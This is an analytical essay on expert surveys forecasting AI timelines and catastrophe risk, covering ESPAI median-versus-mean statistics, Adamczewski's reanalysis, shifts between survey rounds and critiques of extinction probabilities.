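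The same check reveals a contradiction in their appendix. In one table, 71% of people who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%. In another, the median probability among those who had thought more is 5%. If both tables describe the same people, at least one figure is wrong. The 71% is more doubtful, because it is hard to reconcile with the 38% for the whole sample.

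### What the 5% does not mean

AI Impacts explains that the 5% figure is the probability of human extinction given by the researcher in the middle. It is often misread as the share of researchers who expect extinction.

"Expecting" an outcome usually means thinking it more likely than not. The closest figure is the 9% of respondents in 2022 who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 50% chance, though this includes people who thought the chances were exactly even. The 9% happens to be near the 5% figure, but the two measure different things.

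Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* makes the median sound like a shared estimate. Its first sentence describes the 5% as the chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but the median was 10% on the version of the question that specified loss of control, and all three versions included disempowerment as well as extinction. Scientific American covered the same survey under the headline "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". The critics in that article objected to the questions and the speculation they invited, so the two headlines do not reflect different calculations.

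### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

Forecasts of dates need more processing, because each respondent gives three year-and-probability pairs for a milestone. AI Impacts combines the answers from both formats in three steps.

1. It collects each person's three pairs. One researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. (These were the median answers in 2023 among those who filled in the years.)
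2. It fits a smooth curve to the three points, giving a probability for every year. The curve comes from the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at zero and have two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. For this researcher, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fit well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at the three points.
3. It takes the mean of everyone's curves, year by year. If three people's curves give HLMI by 2040 probabilities of 10%, 30% and 80%, the combined curve gives 40%. The published date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

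To find the best fit in the second step, AI Impacts minimises the sum of the squared errors:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²,

where each p is a probability the respondent gave for time t, and F(t) is the curve's probability at that time.

Averaging the curves keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the result, as they can when the years are averaged. AI Impacts records "never" as 100,000,000 years. Among the people who filled in years, the median wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years. Four answers of "never" from 875 people would be enough to produce a mean that large. On the combined curve, those four answers would lower the probability for any year by less than half a percentage point.

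### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested whether other reasonable ways of analysing the answers would change the dates forecast in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts published the report and announced it in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, along with open-source code for repeating the analysis or trying other methods.

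One concern was that the gamma curve, with only two adjustable numbers, usually cannot pass through all three of a person's points. In one case, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, cutting the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%. This counts as a small mistake under squared error because the two probabilities are only ten percentage points apart. Adamczewski estimates that the method fits more than 15% of the answers extremely poorly.

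Adamczewski tried a different measure of error, other standard families of curves and "flexible" curves that pass through all three points. None changed the combined forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. His finding that the flexible curves hardly matter is more convincing because he had some reason to present them favourably. He developed them, and the software for fitting them is a paid service.

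Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean had a larger effect. The answers from respondents who filled in probabilities show the difference before any curve fitting:

| Milestone | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 10% | 18.3% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 30% | 34.7% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 50% | 54.6% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 0% | 6.0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 2% | 12.3% |
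| FAOL within 50 years | 10% | 24.7% |

A minority of respondents who expect early automation raise the mean probability for early years. For later years, by which most respondents consider automation nearly certain, a minority who think it may take centuries hold the mean down. The median curve therefore starts lower, rises faster and ends higher than the mean curve. For full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%. With opinion so divided, neither a mean nor a median describes a typical respondent well.

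Adamczewski considered a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%. For two people who answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the lower answer drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric method gives 1.0%. But the method fails on the ESPAI data, because a single answer of 0% can pull the combined result to zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

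His preferred forecast uses medians and flexible curves, and pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL. The table compares it with the results of the original method:

| Method | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

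(Grace and colleagues give 2116 for FAOL, six years later than Adamczewski's figure.)

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling the two questions. When Adamczewski kept them separate, his methods gave 50% dates very similar to the original ones. When he pooled them, he gave the two sets of answers equal weight, although more than twice as many people forecast HLMI as FAOL. Counting every respondent equally would have produced an earlier date.

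He pools the questions because readers tend to remember a single date, and separate results let them pick the one they like. Among 20 articles that cited the survey, he found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date. The sample is small, but it supports his worry about selective reporting. Pooling also has a drawback, since the pooled date of 2073 is not the forecast for either question and hides the large gap between them.

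A LessWrong post presented his report under the title *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. That is true for readers who had heard only the 2047 figure, but those who had heard only 2116 could equally say that the timelines are shorter.

Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, but he is much surer that charts should show how widely respondents differ. The original charts include a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average forecast. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, and a casual reader could mistake that narrowness for agreement among respondents. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Some of that spread comes from differences in the wording and format of the questions they were asked.

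### How much of the gap between surveys this explains

The method of summarising has a modest effect on the year when HLMI becomes 50% likely. In 2023, among respondents who gave years, the median answer was 20 years and the combined curve gave 17. Among those who gave probabilities, the median reached 50% at 40 years and the combined curve at 34. These three- and six-year differences are much smaller than the 17-year gap between the two formats or the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL. The choice of method matters more to someone preparing for early arrival, because the median chance of HLMI within ten years was 10% and the mean was 18%.

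For estimates of catastrophe, the choice between median and mean can explain much of an apparent gap. Müller and Bostrom's 18% for "extremely bad" is 13 points above the 2022 ESPAI median of 5%, but four points above that survey's mean of 14%. It is nine points above the 2023 mean of 9%, and that gap needs another explanation. The 18% also depends on how Müller and Bostrom pooled their four groups.

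The choice between median and mean also affects how different two groups appear. Attendees at the Summit on Existential Security gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. Their median was five times ESPAI's median of 5% for its general question about AI, but their mean was about twice ESPAI's mean of 16.2%. Kestin and Soares quote both ESPAI figures, which makes this kind of comparison possible. The median of 70% in their own survey after the Harvard talk is less exact than it looks, because it is the midpoint of the 60–80% range that the median respondent chose.

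This choice cannot explain other gaps. Zhang and colleagues' 2% and ESPAI's 5% for "extremely bad" are both medians. So are the 3% and 0.38% that experts and superforecasters, respectively, gave for extinction from AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The choice also cannot explain the UCL survey's 3.4%, which is not an average of probabilities.

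## When the survey was taken and how earlier forecasts fared

ESPAI is the longest record of how researchers' opinions have changed, since AI Impacts has kept most of its questions the same since 2016. The date by which HLMI becomes 50% likely hardly moved for six years, then came 13 years closer between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Views of the outcome changed at different times:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
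|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI 50% likely by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Years away at the time | 45 | 37 | 24 |
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

(The 37 years come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which gave the date as 2059.)

Between 2016 and 2022, the median for "extremely good" halved, although the expected date of HLMI stayed almost the same. Over the following year, the expected date moved much earlier, but that median did not change, and the median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%. Researchers still became less worried on average that year. Grace and colleagues report that the mean for "extremely bad" dropped from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% dropped from 48% to 38%.

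The lower mean is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points in both years, a five-point drop would be more than four times its standard error. Missing answers could explain part of the drop, because only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered the long-run impact question, and the other 179 may have been less worried. But even if all 179 had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would still have been 10.6%.

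### A change of mind or a change of sample

The earlier date for HLMI in the 2023 survey probably did not result from the addition of new venues. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023, but about 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the original two conferences, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

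The researchers who publish at the same conference also change from year to year. If newcomers expected HLMI much sooner than established researchers, the combined forecast could move without anyone changing their mind. But the newcomers would have needed extreme views to shift it by 13 years. If a third of the 2023 respondents were new to the field and the rest still expected HLMI in 2060, the newcomers would have had to expect it in 2021, two years before they took the survey. If half were new, they would have had to expect it in 2034. Both figures treat the combined date as a simple average. In the 2023 data, time in the field had no significant effect on the forecast, so most of the shift was probably a real change of opinion.

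ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI came out between the two rounds. The survey cannot show which of these affected the answers, or whether respondents reacted to the technology itself or to the attention it received.

The change was much smaller for specific tasks. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. Researchers gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, and on average the dates moved only one year earlier. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts also asked about in 2016, researchers now gave later dates than respondents had then. Apparently, either the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about many narrow tasks, or later respondents kept placing them a few years away, even as the forecast for HLMI moved earlier.

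### The same people three years apart

Surveying the same people again avoids the problem of a changing sample. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed respondents from the 2016 ESPAI, using the original definition of HLMI, and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. The group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062, 46 years after the first survey, to 2076, 57 years after the second. With only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant.

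Authors whom the team contacted for the first time gave a date of 2060. The full 2016 sample gave 2058 when Zhang and colleagues reanalysed it by their own method. These similar dates may not mean that opinion was stable, because the new authors were forecasting a less demanding kind of HLMI, which should have produced an earlier date. With the old definition, they might have shown a delay too.

Forecasts for some specific tasks moved the other way. The date by which AI had a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, perhaps because language models had improved quickly. The later ESPAI rounds showed the reverse pattern, with HLMI moving closer and many tasks moving further off. Researchers do not seem to work out their date for HLMI by combining their dates for particular tasks.

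The long-run impact question produced a more hopeful set of medians in 2019 than in 2023, for which the figures come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on LessWrong:

| Outcome | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% |
| On balance good | 27% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 2% | 5% |

The median for "extremely good" was 20% in both 2016 and 2019 and 10% in both 2022 and 2023, so optimism about the best outcome probably faded after 2019. The trend for "extremely bad" is less clear, because the median was 2% in 2019 but 5% in the ESPAI surveys before and after it. AI Impacts notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions in the 2019 survey, which may explain the dip.

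### Opinion since 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth ESPAI in 2024. In October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", and the list of posts on its blog still did not include them in January 2026. The newest published figures in the series therefore appear to be from the October 2023 survey, which was taken before most of the systems now in use existed.

In 2023, AI Impacts first asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, including only 5% who chose "much slower", while 27% preferred the current speed and 39% preferred faster progress. These answers describe opinion about the speed of AI progress in 2023, and someone who was content with that speed might well want slower progress now.

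Grace and colleagues note that the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. LEAP's experts gave a much later median for AGI of 2050 in April and May 2026, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving this century.

There is no earlier round to compare these AGI dates with, although the Forecasting Research Institute published them under a title about experts updating their timelines. The question it repeated from 2025 was about the size of AI's impact. Panelists predicted where AI would stand in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

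Over nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These averages cover only people who answered both times, so the increases came from people changing their forecasts. Most changes were small. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The scale measures only how much AI changes the world, so a catastrophe and a golden age could both reach level 10.

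### Milestones with dates attached

Forecasts made years ago can now be compared with events, although many are not yet due. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide*, list some of the dates from the 2016 ESPAI: AI would outdo people at driving trucks by 2027, at retail work by 2031, at writing bestsellers by 2049 and at surgery by 2053. (The bestseller date differs from the 2059 that Zhang and colleagues give for the same survey, probably because they combined the answers differently.)

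Each milestone was forecast to have a 50% chance of arriving by its date, so one early or late arrival does not show that a forecast was bad. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about half of the milestones would arrive before their dates.

Some of the milestones in the 2023 survey arrived early. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download an open-source language model and fine-tune it (train it further) to do better on a chosen test, with no human help beyond a one-sentence description. By the end of 2025, AI had scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning the language model GPT-2, where a score of 1 matches the level set by human experts. The result covers only five of the seven problems, but it suggests that the 2028 date was, if anything, too late.

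In mathematics, the wording of a forecast determines what counts as success. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous questions in mathematics.

ESPAI's version of the task is stricter. The AI receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans", so a proof that people guided would not count. However, the problem does not have to be a Millennium Prize problem, and AI Impacts counts a task as feasible once a leading lab could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve such a problem.

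LEAP's experts have underestimated AI progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of those problems soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, so scores on later sets could be lower.

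In spring 2026 the panel also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, and before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. That was most of the increase the experts had expected over eight months.

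### Forecasts for 2025

Not every group has underestimated AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. These forecasters were very different from ESPAI's respondents. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from it.

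| What they forecast | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
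| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. It was much less accurate on AI revenue, which was nearly double the forecast, and on public concern about AI, which was less than a third of the forecast. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

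The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI counts the 30% forecast as an underestimate, which is fair, but it is weak evidence of poor judgement. If the three events were independent and the forecasters' probabilities were exactly right, all three would still happen about 12% of the time.

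### From capabilities to long-run impact

Epoch AI's review gives little reason to think that the people who best predicted recent AI progress should also be trusted more about extinction. People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Two people can also agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about HLMI, because one of them thinks benchmark scores are a poor measure of ability to do real work. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts predicted AI benchmarks better than superforecasters did, but a forecaster's accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their concern about long-term risks.

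Errors about the speed of AI progress affect some estimates of risk more than others. ESPAI's long-run impact question assumes HLMI and sets no time limit, so a respondent who learns that HLMI will come 20 years sooner need not change their answer. They might raise it if they think people will have less time to prepare. LEAP's experts seem to think speed matters, since their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If someone shared those estimates and assumed progress would be either slow or rapid, raising their chance of rapid progress from 25% to 50% would raise their overall estimate from 4% to 6%.

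The forecasting record on capabilities is therefore a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the median researcher did in 2023, but it is a much weaker guide to what such AI would do. Humanity's long-run future depends on far more than test scores, and forecasters who were nearly right about test scores one year ahead were wrong by a factor of two about revenue in the same year.

Waiting will not settle the matter either. The tournament's experts gave a 97% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by 2100, and its superforecasters gave 99.62%. If that proves true, someone who had considered the two estimates equally credible should be only about 51% confident in the superforecasters' figure.

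### The objection that there is no data

Some critics conclude that the probabilities are worthless. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls a stated chance of extinction "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts draw on physics and long weather records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. She quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" when estimating this risk. She thinks a forecast that combines many such guesses is still a guess.

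The last point is partly right, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person. Grace and colleagues note that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate. If 2,704 respondents each missed the true probability by about 20 points in random directions, their average would typically be off by only 0.4 points. But if a shared mistaken assumption made every estimate five points too high, the average would also be five points too high, however many people replied. The large framing effects in ESPAI suggest that such shared errors exist, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

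More formal methods have not solved the problem. Grace and colleagues describe several explicit models for predicting when AI will reach human level or transform society. Their median dates run from 2052, for a model based on comparisons with biology, to later than 3000, for one based on how many insights researchers still need. The models make their assumptions easier to inspect, but people still have to choose them.

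Shendruk also writes that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's, which is too strong a claim about AI capabilities. When METR's record for the length of software tasks AI could manage was 1.5 hours, the public expected AI to reach eight hours in 2037, and LEAP's experts expected it in 2030. The record rose to more than three hours within weeks, which favours the earlier date. There is no comparable test for forecasts of extinction, so her claim could be true of those.

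AI Impacts replies that policy has to rest on some guess about the future, even if nobody states it. A lack of data does not support a probability of zero any more than it supports 5%. But we cannot tell from researchers' answers whether the true figure is 1% or 10%. According to Wiblin and Harris, Grace has herself called such forecasts weak evidence.
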